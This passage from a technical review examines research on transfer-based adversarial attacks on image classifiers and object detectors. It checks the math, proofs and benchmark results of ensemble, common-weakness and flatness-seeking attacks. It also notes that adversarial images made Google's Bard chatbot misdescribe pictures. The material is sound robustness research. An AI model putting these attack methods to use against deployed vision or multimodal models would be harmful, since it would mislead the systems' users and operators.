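It also makes diversity appear to grow with the ensemble, even when the adversarial example stays the same. If someone fixes an example in advance and draws N independent surrogates, the variance of their outputs is on average (N − 1)/N times the variance over all models. That is zero with one surrogate, 75% of the full variance with four, and 94% with 18. As measured diversity rises, measured vulnerability falls by the same amount on average, so the expected loss does not change.

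### Experiments with 54 small networks

Yao and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 using 54 small networks from six architectures, three fully connected and three convolutional. For each of the three datasets, they trained nine versions of each architecture, one for each combination of three image transformations and three strengths of weight decay.

The first experiment ran MI-FGSM for 20 steps, twice the usual number, and recorded the success rate, loss and variance after each step. The attack maximised cross-entropy, but the plots show squared error to match the theorem. The second experiment was the test with up to 18 surrogates. The success rate rose with both the number of steps and the number of surrogates, but the variance changed less consistently.

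| What increased | Dataset and surrogates | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Rose, then fell |
| Steps | CIFAR-10, fully connected | Rose |
| Steps | CIFAR-10, convolutional | Fell with weak weight decay, rose with stronger |
| Surrogates | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Rose |
| Surrogates | CIFAR-10 | Sometimes fell |

The variance was also small. During the 20 steps, it was about a tenth of the loss, so doubling it without changing the vulnerability would raise the loss by about 10%. As surrogates were added on CIFAR-10, it was about a hundredth of the vulnerability, so the same doubling would raise the loss by about 1%.

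Yao and colleagues conclude that vulnerability accounts for most of the change in transferability error and that the falls in variance on CIFAR-10 hardly affect the success rate. They link the rise and fall of the variance partly to a trade-off between diversity and the complexity of the surrogates. They also compare it with research showing that, in ordinary training, variance first grows and then shrinks as networks become wider. They leave a full explanation to future work.

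The example with outputs of 1 and −1 suggests a simpler explanation, that variance rises as an attack begins to fool some of the models and falls once it fools most of them. This would produce the curve seen on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without any change in the complexity of the networks. It could also explain the results for the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, if the attack had already fooled most of those with weak weight decay, but the experiments do not test this.

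The decomposition is an equation that holds for any set of numbers, so the results that Yao and colleagues present as validation could not have contradicted it. The experiments can show only how large the terms are and how they change, and even this evidence is limited. Their formula for measuring diversity uses the surrogates, but they measured success on the ResNet-18. The diversity in the theorem concerns all possible targets, and it remains unknown because a single target has no variance across models.

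Another problem is that the diversity measure depends on the scale of the logits. For tasks with more than two labels, diversity is defined as the variance of the logit for the correct class. Doubling every model's logits leaves their predicted labels unchanged but quadruples this variance. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, weaker weight decay raised both the variance and the success rate. Weaker weight decay allows larger weights, which can produce larger logits, so some of the extra variance may come from larger logits rather than more disagreement about the label.

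### Is the advice still sound?

Yao and colleagues still recommend diverse surrogates despite the small variances, and they call diversity "crucial" in their plain-language summary. They could still be right, because different surrogates might lead the attack to an example with higher vulnerability. That benefit would not appear in the diversity term. Yang and colleagues found that ensembles of mixed architectures transferred slightly better than those from a single family, but their comparison of success rates doesn't show which term changed.

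Yao and colleagues also note that some successful attacks make the surrogates differ more, while others make them agree more. They suggest that the first kind raises diversity and the second raises vulnerability. This is possible, but the split is then compatible with either strategy working, so an attacker cannot use it to choose between them. In their conference slides, they leave open which models in an ensemble are the "key" ones.

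The paper's page at ICML, the machine-learning conference that published it in July 2025, shows no reviews, and there appears to be no published reply to the decomposition. The nearest outside evidence comes from ordinary ensembles, in which classifiers predict together. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, 2023) examined nearly 600 ensembles of neural networks. Encouraging members to make different predictions often made ensembles of large networks worse, and discouraging it often did no harm. Using different architectures need not weaken the members, but it still meant giving up gains available from other choices. Abe suggests building ensembles from more powerful models even if they are less diverse. Yao and colleagues cite this work as a motivation for their definition of diversity, although its findings weigh against their advice. Attacks might behave differently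 from ordinary ensembles, however.

The split would be more useful as a measurement on models not used in the attack. A researcher could build examples with 1, 4 and 16 surrogates, test them on several dozen new models, and compute both terms along with the success rate. Using outputs between −1 and 1 would avoid the problem of scale. If an attack fails on most models, low variance would mean it barely affects any of them, while high variance would mean it works well on some kinds of model but not others. If variance is high, the obvious next step would be to add a surrogate of the kind that still resists the attack.

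## Does it help to be close to every surrogate's optimum in a flat region?

The fourth account is about where to look for an adversarial example, whereas vulnerability and diversity describe how models respond to one the attacker has already found. Each model has an optimum, a nearby input at which an attack on that model alone works as well as it locally can. In *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that an adversarial example transfers best if it is close to every model's optimum and the loss around it is flat. If the loss is flat, an example that misses an optimum by a little still works almost as well. They call an input with both properties a common weakness, and an input can have these properties to varying degrees.

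### The loss around an optimum

Let pᵢ be the optimum of model i nearest to the adversarial example x. A second-order Taylor expansion around pᵢ gives

L(fᵢ(x), y) ≈ L(fᵢ(pᵢ), y) − ½ (x − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (x − pᵢ).

The first term is the loss at the optimum, and the second is what the attacker gives up by being at x instead. The matrix Hᵢ measures how sharply the loss curves downwards in each direction. There is no first-order term because the gradient is zero at a smooth peak. (The paper minimises the negated loss, so its version has a plus sign.)

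With a single pixel value, H is just a number. Suppose a model's loss peaks at 8 and the adversarial example is 2 away from the peak. If H = 2, its loss is 8 − ½ × 2 × 2² = 4. Halving the distance raises the loss to 7, and so does flattening the peak by dividing H by four, to 0.5.

Averaged over all models, the expansion approximates the population risk. The attacker could also raise this risk by finding higher peaks, but Chen and colleagues expect little gain from that. They cite proofs that a neural network's local optima are nearly as good as its global optimum. But those proofs concern the weights a network learns in training, not changes to an image within a budget. A peak's height can matter more than its flatness. If the flat peak above reached only 4, the loss at a distance of 2 would be 3, worse for the attacker than the loss of 4 near the sharp peak.

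### Separating curvature from distance

To treat curvature and distance separately, Chen and colleagues first note that (x − pᵢ)ᵀHᵢ(x − pᵢ) is at most ‖Hᵢ‖ × |x − pᵢ|². Here ‖Hᵢ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. They then assume that this norm has zero covariance with the distance, so that models with sharper peaks tend to be neither nearer nor further away. This gives

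average of (x − pᵢ)ᵀHᵢ(x − pᵢ) ≤ (average of ‖Hᵢ‖) × (average of |x − pᵢ|²).

Without the assumption, the bound can fail. Suppose half the models have curvature 1 at distance 1, and the other half have curvature 3 at distance 3. The left-hand side is (1 × 1 + 3 × 9)/2 = 14, but the right-hand side is 2 × 5 = 10. If the curvatures are swapped, so that the sharper peaks are nearer, the left-hand side is (3 × 1 + 1 × 9)/2 = 6 and the bound holds.

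The stated assumption is also slightly too weak, because the proof needs curvature to have zero covariance with the squared distance, not just with the distance. For example, if distances of 1, 2 and 3 are equally common and have curvatures of 2, 1 and 2 respectively, curvature and distance have zero covariance, but the left-hand side is 8 and the right-hand side is about 7.8.

Chen and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that curvature describes the shape of the loss landscape and distance describes its position. But near a smooth peak, the gradient equals the curvature times the distance to the peak, so for a given gradient a flatter peak is further away. This link makes the covariance between curvature and distance negative, which keeps the bound valid but loosens it. The Frobenius norm loosens it more. For a 224 × 224 colour image with the same curvature in every direction,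 the right-hand side is 388 times the left-hand side when all models are alike.

### Where the number of surrogates comes in

Nothing so far depends on how many surrogates the attacker has. To include that number in a simple model, suppose the optima of different models follow a Gaussian distribution around a common centre, with variance σ² in each dimension. Suppose also that an ensemble attack on n surrogates ends at the mean of their n optima.

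The mean misses the centre by an error with variance σ²/n per dimension. A new model's optimum is scattered around the same centre with variance σ². The two are independent, so their variances add, and the expected squared distance from the adversarial example to the new model's optimum is

σ²(1 + 1/n) per dimension.

The mean is closer to the surrogates' own optima because it depends on them. There, the expected squared distance is σ²(1 − 1/n).

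| Surrogates | To a surrogate's optimum | To a new model's optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2σ² |
| 2 | 0.5σ² | 1.5σ² |
| 4 | 0.75σ² | 1.25σ² |
| 16 | 0.94σ² | 1.06σ² |
| No limit | σ² | σ² |

Adding surrogates makes the attack worse on the surrogates themselves but better on new models, as in several of the experiments above. Four surrogates bring three quarters of the possible improvement. The remaining σ² comes from differences between the models, so more surrogates cannot remove it. The attacker can reduce it only by finding a region where the optima lie closer together. With four surrogates, moving to a region where σ² is 20% smaller helps as much as adding an unlimited number of surrogates.

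In this model, the remaining possible increase in loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as it does in the theorem that Liu and colleagues proved in 2024. This does not match their measurements, in which the loss rose by a steady amount each time n doubled.

The attack ends at the plain mean of the surrogates' optima only if all the surrogates have the same curvature. Otherwise, it ends closer to the optima of the sharper surrogates. Suppose one surrogate has its optimum at 0 and a curvature of 9, and another has its optimum at 10 and a curvature of 1. The average loss is then highest at 1, close to the sharper surrogate's optimum, rather than at the mean of 5.

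Chen and colleagues make the same Gaussian assumption but use it to compare two candidate examples. If the surrogates' optima cluster much more tightly around one candidate, an F-test, which compares variances, indicates that the optima of unseen models do too. With six surrogates and one dimension, one variance must be about five times the other to pass the test at the 5% level. The test also assumes that the attacker did not use these variances to choose the candidates, but an attack that searches for places where the surrogates' optima are close may find some where they are close by chance.

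### How the attack works

The Common Weakness Attack (CWA) has one part that seeks flatness and another that seeks closeness. Each round goes as follows:

1. Compute the ensemble's gradient at the current image and take a small step against it, which makes the attack worse.
2. From there, visit the surrogates one at a time. At each, compute that surrogate's gradient, scale it to length 1, add it to a running total and step along the total.
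3. Measure the overall change from the image at the start of the round, and add it to a second running total kept across rounds.
4. Move the original image of the round by a fixed amount in the direction of the sign of that total, and pull back any pixel value that has left the budget.

The backward step adapts Sharpness-Aware Minimization, a method for training networks. Reducing the curvature directly would require third derivatives of the loss, which take a lot of computation. The attack is instead meant to raise the loss at a nearby point where it is low, so that images near the final one also have a high loss. When Chen and colleagues use this part alone, the step back is a fifteenth of the budget and the step forward is a fifth. Before momentum is applied, a pixel value therefore moves by two fifteenths of the budget if its gradient has the same sign at both points, and by four fifteenths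 if the sign changes.

The tour of the surrogates, which they call the Cosine Similarity Encourager, is meant to bring the optima closer by aligning the gradients. Take two surrogates with gradients g₁ and g₂, and leave out the scaling for simplicity. After a step of βg₁, the second surrogate's gradient is no longer exactly g₂. It has changed by β times the rate at which g₂ changes along g₁. Visiting the surrogates in the opposite order changes g₁ in the same way. Averaged over both orders, the tour moves the image by

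β(g₁ + g₂) + ½β² × (gradient of g₁ · g₂).

The β term is the ordinary ensemble attack, and the β² term moves the image towards places where the two gradients have a larger dot product. If the gradients are scaled to length 1, the β² term approximately increases the cosine of the angle between them instead.

This derivation requires very small steps, but the steps in the experiments are large. Chen and colleagues set the step size β to 50, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation that changes every pixel value by the full budget of 16/255 has a length of about 24, so a single step can exceed the budget, and clipping then brings the image back within it. They found that success rises with β and then levels off or falls, and they attribute the decline to the approximation's growing error. The attack's success is therefore weak evidence that it works by aligning gradients.

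### Do aligned gradients mean closer optima?

Chen and colleagues link alignment to closeness with a second theorem. Let gᵢ be surrogate i's gradient at the adversarial example.

1. Near a smooth optimum, pᵢ − x = Hᵢ⁻¹gᵢ. Each squared distance is therefore at most M|gᵢ|², where M is the largest value of ‖Hᵢ⁻¹‖² among the surrogates.
2. The sum of the |gᵢ|² equals |g₁ + … + gₙ|² minus twice the sum of the dot products over all pairs.
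3. At the ensemble's optimum, the gradients add up to zero, so only the dot products remain.

The result is

average of |x − pᵢ|² ≤ −(2M/n) × (sum of gᵢ · gⱼ over all pairs).

The bound falls as the dot products rise, so they conclude that an attacker should maximise them.

The third step can fail at the edge of the budget, where the loss may still be rising when the limit stops the attack. Suppose the attack changes a single pixel value, and the losses of two surrogates both have a gradient of 2 at the limit. The dot product of the gradients is 4, so the right-hand side of the bound is −4M. A squared distance cannot be negative, so the bound is false in this case.

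The measured gradients do not appear to add up to zero either. Six gradients of equal length that added up to zero would have an average pairwise cosine of −0.2. The actual average is probably about 0.02 with MI-FGSM, as estimated earlier, and about 0.03 with CWA.

When the gradients add up to zero, their cosine can fail to show how close the optima are. With two surrogates, g₁ = −g₂, so the cosine is −1 however far apart the optima are. The dot product can still vary, but its sum over all pairs is never positive. Chen and colleagues say they switched from dot products to cosines partly because maximising the dot product can make the gradients explode, but that can happen only if the gradients do not add up to zero.

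Flatness also weakens this bound, because M grows as the curvature shrinks. Suppose two surrogates have optima at 0 and 10, and the attack ends at 5.

| Curvature of both | Gradients | Dot product | M | Bound on squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 and 5 | −25 | 1 | 25 |
| 0.1 | −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.25 | 100 | 25 |

Flattening the loss improves the dot product a hundredfold without bringing the optima any closer. Under the first theorem a flatter loss is better, but it also makes the same dot product a weaker guarantee that the optima are close.

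A further problem is that the theorem does not apply to ordinary ResNets as it stands. Within small regions of input space, their logits are exactly linear in the pixel values, so the cross-entropy loss on the true label can only curve upwards or stay straight and has no smooth peak. The optima of an untargeted attack therefore lie on the boundaries between regions or at the edge of the perturbation budget. For a classifier with a thousand labels, the loss also curves in at most 999 independent directions out of the image's 150,528, so H has no inverse. The theory might still describe a smoothed version of the loss.

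### Tests on 31 classifiers

Chen and colleagues used six surrogates: four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained models, a ResNet-50 and a transformer called XCiT-S12. They attacked 1,000 images for ten rounds with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The 31 targets were 16 ordinary models, eight adversarially trained ones and seven with other defences. Six of the seven protect a ResNet-50, so they test the defence more than transfer to a new architecture.

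The largest gains came on adversarially trained transformers. Success on XCiT-M12 rose from 22.8% with MI-FGSM to nearly 78% with CWA and momentum, and on XCiT-L12 from 19.8% to nearly 72%. On many ordinary models, success was close to 100%, which makes the two parts of the attack hard to compare. The table shows the average success rate for each group of targets in an additional experiment without momentum, which leaves more room for differences to show.

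| Attack, without momentum | 16 ordinary models (%) | 8 adversarially trained (%) | 7 other defences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative attack | 69.8 | 29.8 | 88.6 |
| Flatness only | 84.1 | 36.5 | 91.0 |
| Alignment only | 89.7 | 73.6 | 91.0 |
| Both | 85.2 | 76.5 | 83.5 |

Alignment and flatness each help alone, but their gains do not add up as the theory suggests. Adding flatness to alignment gains three points on the adversarially trained models and loses more than that on the other two groups. Momentum does not always fix this. With momentum and a budget of 4/255, alignment alone beat the combined attack on all 16 ordinary models, averaging 61.7% against 59.1%. Flatness alone averaged 59.2%, and MI-FGSM averaged 52.4%.

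The combined attack computes two gradients per surrogate in each round, twice as many as MI-FGSM. But extra computation does not seem to explain its advantage in the main test, because Chen and colleagues report that it did better after five rounds than the other attacks did after any number of rounds they tried.

To check the mechanism, they also plotted the loss of adversarially trained models around examples from MI-FGSM and from CWA. They found each model's optimum by continuing the attack on that model directly, then plotted the loss along the line from the example towards that optimum. Around the CWA example, the curves were flatter and the optima were closer together. This fits the proposed mechanism, although the loss along one line is little evidence of how it behaves in other directions.

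### Did the surrogates matter more than the method?

The gain on adversarially trained models almost disappears when none of the surrogates is adversarially trained. With only the four ordinary ResNets as surrogates, the average success rate on the eight adversarially trained targets is 34.8% for MI-FGSM and 36.7% for CWA with momentum. Chen and colleagues say that their method makes full use of a surrogate that resembles the target, while in other attacks the remaining surrogates outweigh it.

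Scaling the gradients could produce this effect without any common weakness. MI-FGSM averages the logits and computes one gradient, so surrogates with large gradients dominate it. CWA scales each surrogate's gradient to length 1 during the tour. Suppose two surrogates have gradients at right angles, one ten times as long as the other. Their plain average has a cosine of 0.995 with the longer gradient and only 0.10 with the shorter. After scaling, the cosine is 0.71 with both. If the adversarially trained surrogates have the shorter gradients, scaling alone would give them much more influence. A fair control would scale the gradients and average them at a single point, with no backward step and no tour.

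The choice of surrogates also affects transfer to transformers. The table gives average attack success on three ordinary targets (ViT-B/16, Swin-S and MaxViT-T) for two ensembles without adversarially trained models. All the attacks use momentum.

| Four surrogates | MI-FGSM (%) | Flatness (%) | Alignment (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNets | 58.3 | 67.7 | 55.0 | 53.1 |
| Three Inception-type networks and a ResNet | 56.6 | 64.9 | 59.2 | 57.9 |

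Here flatness raises success by eight or nine points, while alignment gives a small gain with one ensemble and a loss with the other. In the main test, which included the two adversarially trained surrogates, alignment raised success on ViT-B/16 by about 30 points. Closeness to the surrogates' optima may help only if the ensemble includes a model whose optimum is near the target's. If all the surrogates are similar, their optima can be close together but far from a transformer's.

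Results from other groups vary in the same way. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, with four ordinary convolutional surrogates, CWA did worse than the plain ensemble attack. Its average success rate on the four transformers was 39.7%, compared with 54.4% for the plain ensemble. It fooled ResNet-50, one of its own surrogates, 87.1% of the time, compared with 99.4%. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that methods that adjust the surrogates' weights or gradients outperform plain averaging. Only one of the four methods they cite for this had a higher average than the plain ensemble in their table, and the difference was 0.3 points.

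*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* reports a modest gain for CWA over MI-FGSM with a more varied ensemble. The five surrogates include two convolutional networks, a transformer and two adversarially trained models, and the perturbation budget is 4/255. On ordinary convolutional targets, CWA averages 59.6% and MI-FGSM 55.1%. On transformers and similar networks, the averages are 25.3% and 23.2%.

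Other successes are harder to attribute to CWA because they combine it with another method. Liu and colleagues chose CWA for their 2024 scaling study because gradients can cancel under plain averaging, but they also added SSA, which alters the image's frequencies before computing each gradient. In a comparison of two target labels and three models, adding SSA raised the average success rate from 53% to 67%. In the original CWA paper, Chen and colleagues tested SSA with and without CWA on Google's chatbot Bard, using 100 images. At a budget of 32/255, adding CWA raised the share of images Bard misdescribed from 20% to 28%.

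### A patch against object detectors

Chen and colleagues also tested the attack on object detectors, which find and label the objects in a picture. They trained one visible patch to work on many images instead of altering each image slightly. They measured mean average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. A lower score means a stronger attack. They made patches using YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, then tested them on new images with those two detectors and six others. The last column averages the results on the six unseen detectors.

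| Patch made with | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Six unseen detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 alone | 12.35 | 69.21 | 54.9 |
| YOLOv5 alone | 34.17 | 7.98 | 41.1 |
| Both, plain averaging | 8.08 | 19.21 | 37.4 |
| Both, CWA | 2.32 | 2.06 | 12.4 |

Plain averaging improves on the better single-detector patch by less than four points on the unseen detectors, while CWA improves on it by almost 29. The plain ensemble patch looks much like the patch made with YOLOv5 alone. Chen and colleagues suspect that plain averaging relies mainly on YOLOv5, which they found easier to attack, and that CWA finds a weakness both detectors share.

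However, CWA also beats the single-detector patches on the detectors used to make them. The CWA patch reduces YOLOv3's precision to 2.32, while the patch made for YOLOv3 alone reduces it to 12.35. An attack optimised for one detector should fool it at least as well as an attack that must also fool another, at least on the images used to make the patch. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to their patch also transferring better between images. This is plausible, since the test images were new, but the single-detector patches may also have been poorly optimised. In that case, part of the gain on the six unseen detectors would come from a better search for the patch. Running CWA on YOLOv3 alone and on YOLOv5 alone would separate the effect of the search from that of attacking both detectors.

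## Does flatness predict transfer when it is tested?

The idea that flatness helps transfer covers three claims. The first and simplest is that adversarial examples in flat regions transfer better than those on sharp peaks. Testing it means measuring the flatness of many examples that work equally well on the surrogate and checking whether the flatter ones fool more targets. The second, stronger claim is that making an example flatter improves its transfer, and testing that requires an attack that changes only flatness. The third is that attacking several surrogates helps because it produces flatter examples. Testing this means checking whether examples get flatter as surrogates are added, and whether the gain in transfer disappears when flatness is held constant. Nearly all the published evidence comes from attacks designed to find flatter examples, so it bears mainly on the second claim.

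### Attacks that search for flat regions

In 2022, Qin and colleagues introduced reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP). An ordinary attack maximises the loss at the adversarial example x′, but RAP maximises the lowest loss it can find nearby:

maximise over x′ [minimum over n of L(f(x′ + n), y)].

Here n is a second small perturbation that works against the attack. The lowest nearby loss equals the loss at x′ minus the largest drop around it, so both a high loss and flat surroundings raise RAP's objective. Suppose one peak reaches 8 but the loss falls to 2 close by, while another reaches 6 and falls only to 5. RAP ranks the second peak higher because it compares the lowest nearby losses, whereas an ordinary attack compares only the peaks and ranks the first higher.

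The PGN attack, from Ge, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, subtracts a penalty proportional to the length of the input gradient. The exact gradient of this penalty involves second derivatives, so the attack estimates it from two ordinary gradients. Let g(x) be the gradient at x, u its direction scaled to length 1, and k a small step. The length of the gradient then grows at a rate of about [g(x) − g(x − ku)]/k. Subtracting λ times this rate from g(x) gives

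(1 − δ) g(x) + δ g(x − ku), with δ = λ/k.

Penalising steepness therefore amounts to averaging the gradient at a point with the gradient slightly downhill from it. In each round, PGN does this at many random points around the example.

Ge and colleagues considered the benefit of flat maxima experimentally verified but acknowledged that a theoretical analysis was lacking. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), which introduced the MEF attack, also describes the theory as underexplored. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) still starts from the belief that flat maxima improve transfer.

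### How these attacks rank under equal settings

The 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues compares 27 gradient-based attacks on the same images, with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate. MEF has the highest average success rate, PGN the second highest, RAP the tenth and GNP the sixteenth. GNP penalises the gradient's length only at the example itself. The benchmark's averages include the surrogate, so the table below averages only the unseen models. VMI-FGSM and GRA use gradients from neighbouring points to steady the attack but have no explicit flatness objective.

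| Attack | Three convolutional targets (%) | Four transformers (%) | Adversarially trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.6 | 22.8 | 40.6 |
| GNP | 59.5 | 30.1 | 41.2 |
| RAP | 78.9 | 43.1 | 42.9 |
| VMI-FGSM | 65.0 | 46.7 | 41.9 |
| GRA | 83.3 | 63.0 | 49.7 |
| PGN | 86.8 | 67.3 | 49.0 |
| MEF | 93.6 | 81.6 | 47.6 |

All four flatness-seeking attacks beat MI-FGSM on every group of targets. With one surrogate, MEF fools the transformers more often than the plain ensemble attack does with four (54.4%). On the adversarially trained model, however, the best of these attacks adds only nine points, and GRA does slightly better than PGN or MEF.

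Still, the ranking does not show that flatness causes the improvement. GRA has no flatness penalty but comes within about four points of PGN on the ordinary targets, while GNP has one and gains much less. Using gradients from many nearby points seems to matter more than the penalty. But the two effects are hard to separate, because averaging gradients over a neighbourhood increases the average loss there, which also favours broad peaks over narrow ones.

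The attacks use the same images, perturbation budget and number of rounds, but not the same amount of computation. An attack that samples 20 neighbours needs at least 20 times as many gradients per round as MI-FGSM. OPS, the strongest attack in the benchmark, fools the transformers 94.8% of the time. It applies image transformations and random perturbations, again without an explicit flatness objective. Wang and colleagues conclude only that flat regions tend to enhance transfer.

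### When a flat example still fails

Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, dispute the belief that flatter examples necessarily transfer better. They begin by splitting the target's loss into two parts:

target loss = surrogate loss + (target loss − surrogate loss).

They call the surrogate loss the "local effectiveness" of the example and the difference in parentheses the "transfer-related loss", D. Suppose an example on a sharp peak has a loss of 10 on the surrogate and 3 on the target, so D = −7. A flatter example might have losses of 6 and 5, so D = −1. Its loss is lower on the surrogate, but it works better against the target. An even flatter example might have losses of 1 and 0.9, so D = −0.1, but it is of little use because both losses are low.

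This split shows that flatness alone does not guarantee transfer. When a model correctly classifies an unaltered photograph with near certainty, the loss is close to zero and barely changes under small changes to the image, yet the photograph doesn't fool other models. The sensible claim is that, among examples with similar surrogate loss, flatter ones transfer better.

Fan and colleagues' main theorem limits the average size of D². For a small perturbation δ, the limit is the sum of the averages of three terms:

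- **Model difference:** D(x)² + C|δ|²|∇D(x)|², which compares the two models on the unaltered image.
- **Slope:** (1 + C)|δ|²|g|², where g is the surrogate's gradient at the adversarial example.
- **Curvature:** 2|δ|² × (sum of |hᵢ|), where hᵢ is the second derivative of the surrogate's loss for pixel value i.

The constant C depends on how common different images are. The derivation goes as follows:

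1. To a first approximation, D changes by ∇D · δ as the image moves from x to x + δ. The square of this change is at most |δ|² times the squared difference between the two models' gradients.
2. Expanding that squared difference gives the squared length of each gradient, minus twice their dot product.
3. The dot product involves the unknown target. Integration by parts moves the derivative from the target onto the surrogate, which produces the curvature term.
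4. The squared length of the target's gradient is replaced by that of the surrogate's, plus a correction for how the models differ on unaltered images.

Only the slope and curvature terms depend on the direction of the perturbation. Fan and colleagues equate flatness with the slope and conclude that an attacker who reduces only the slope may leave the curvature high. They illustrate this with the function sin(x²). Its slope is zero at both x = 0 and x ≈ 1.25, but the size of its second derivative is 2 at the first point and about 6.3 at the second. The sum of slope and curvature is smallest at x ≈ 0.81, where the slope is 1.28 and the curvature is zero.

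Part of the disagreement is over what "flatness" means. In the common-weakness account, it means low curvature around a peak, where the slope is zero. Fan and colleagues' curvature term measures much the same thing. Their bound therefore supports looking for regions with both low slope and low curvature, which many researchers would call flat.

The proof also has gaps. In the third step, integration by parts should produce another term for how the frequency of images changes with x, but the proof omits it. The proof later assumes that the square of a sum of two quantities is at most the sum of their squares, which is false when both are 1, since 2² is more than 1² + 1². Fan and colleagues also assume that adversarial images are rarer than natural ones, but calculate C as though adversarial images were more common. Under the stated assumption, C would be at least 1 and could be very large.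 The theorem is best read as motivation for their attack.

They also infer that a surrogate only needs to make predictions close to the target's on natural images, because similar outputs should imply similar gradients. Tramèr and colleagues' altered digit task is a counterexample, because attacks did not transfer between two models that were both accurate on it.

### Testing how much flatness to seek

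Fan and colleagues' attack, TPA, maximises

L(f(x + δ), y) − λ × (average gradient length at random points around x + δ).

If the gradient is small throughout a neighbourhood, it cannot change much there, so the penalty limits curvature as well as slope. The weight λ sets the balance between flatness and local effectiveness. Fan and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 10, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 8/255, and found that the success rate rose at first and then fell as λ increased. They say that a small λ leaves the example on a peak specific to the surrogate, while a large one makes the attack give too little weight to the loss. This result fits the split's prediction and counts against a simple rule that flatter is always better. But they did not measure the flatness of the examples, so the experiment only relates transfer to the penalty's weight.

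Success also generally rose as they sampled points from a wider neighbourhood, with a slight fall at the largest size for some models.

The main comparison used attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The BSR attack shuffles and rotates blocks of the image.

| Attack | 11 convolutional targets (%) | ViT and Swin (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 77.4 | 49.5 |
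| RAP | 94.1 | 61.7 |
| BSR | 94.2 | 79.7 |
| TPA | 98.8 | 92.3 |

In targeted attacks on ViT, TPA succeeded on 13.4% of images, RAP on 7.3% and MI-FGSM on none.

TPA's lead over RAP fits the theory, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the curvature term, because the two attacks also search differently and TPA combines gradients from ten random points in each round. A closer test would compare TPA with the same attack penalising the gradient only at x + δ. Fan and colleagues did not include GNP or PGN in their comparison. BSR, which doesn't aim for flatness, matched RAP on convolutional networks and clearly beat it on transformers.

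Fan and colleagues' absolute rates are much higher than those in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. MI-FGSM built on ResNet-50 fools ViT on 43.1% of images in Fan and colleagues' test, but on 14.5% in the benchmark. One possible reason is that Fan and colleagues drew images at random and counted every misclassification as a success, including any on images the target would have misclassified without the attack.

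### Deceptive flatness

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, argue that earlier attacks can settle in a region that looks flat but has sharp changes in loss close by. They distinguish two measures of flatness. Zeroth-order flatness is the largest drop in loss within a distance ξ of the example, and first-order flatness is ξ times the largest gradient norm within that distance. Both are lower for flatter examples. They class RAP as targeting zeroth-order flatness and PGN as targeting first-order flatness.

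Suppose the loss is 6 everywhere within a distance of 1 of the example and then falls steeply to 1. With a radius of ξ = 0.5, both measures are zero and the region appears flat. With ξ = 2, both detect the fall. In this example, the radius matters more than the choice of measure. Even at a larger radius, an attack that samples only a few points can miss the steep part and wrongly measure the region as flat.

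Zhang and colleagues propose minimising a weighted average of the two measures and offer a theoretical guarantee that this improves transfer, but the guarantee is weak. The proof first shows that the target's loss is at least the surrogate's loss minus the largest difference between the models near the example, which doesn't involve flatness. The proof uses flatness only to extend this result from the example to the points around it. It also implies that the drop in loss can never exceed the first-order measure, so the guarantee would be tightest with the zeroth-order measure alone.

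Their attack, AFA, computes gradients at four neighbouring points, g₀ to g₃, and moves along

g₀ + g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + λ[½(g₁ − g₀) + ½(g₃ − g₂)].

The term in square brackets comes from the two flatness measures. Because λ is only about 0.003, this term changes the weight of each gradient by less than 0.2%, so AFA follows almost exactly the plain sum of the four gradients. Zhang and colleagues added g₁, g₂ and g₃ separately, to keep the attack from moving in unwanted directions, and found that AFA worked much better with them than without.

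Their ablation shows how much different ingredients contribute. The table gives average success with Inception-v3 as the surrogate on six targets: two ResNets, two adversarially trained networks and two transformers.

| Attack | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| RAP | 39.5 |
| MI-FGSM, averaging gradients at 20 random points | 58.5 |
| PGN | 63.3 |
| AFA with ordinary random sampling | 67.5 |
| AFA with its own sampling method | 69.0 |

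Averaging over random points produces most of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues say it raises average success by 35 percentage points over ordinary MI-FGSM, whereas PGN adds only about five more. AFA with ordinary sampling adds nine but takes 3.8 times as long as the random averaging. Using more random points would probably not account for all nine, because AFA's success rose quickly up to about 13 samples and only slowly after that. Where AFA takes the extra gradients may therefore help. Two of its three additional points lie a step downhill, much like PGN's second point.

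RAP's low average comes from the four targets that are not ResNets, where it averages 18.9%, compared with 48.9% for random averaging. On the two ResNets, it averages 80.6%, slightly better than random averaging at 77.7%. The shortfall on the other four suggests that seeking flatness is not enough for transfer to unfamiliar models. But RAP searched only within 16/255 of the example, while PGN and AFA sampled within 48/255, so the comparison can't separate the effects of flatness type and neighbourhood size.

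The ranking of these attacks also varies between studies. Zhang and colleagues test NCS, the sampling method that MEF uses. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, NCS fools ViT on 40.9% of images, compared with 47.7% for PGN. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, MEF fools ViT on 68.4% of images, compared with 50.1% for PGN.

Zhang and colleagues tried to show that AFA finds flatter examples by plotting the surrogate's loss along two random directions around examples made from a few images. AFA's peaks looked the flattest. But the plots are poor evidence of flatness, because a loss could look level in them and still fall steeply in the few directions that matter. Each image has 268,203 pixel values, so the slope along a random direction is typically only about 1/500 of the slope along the gradient.

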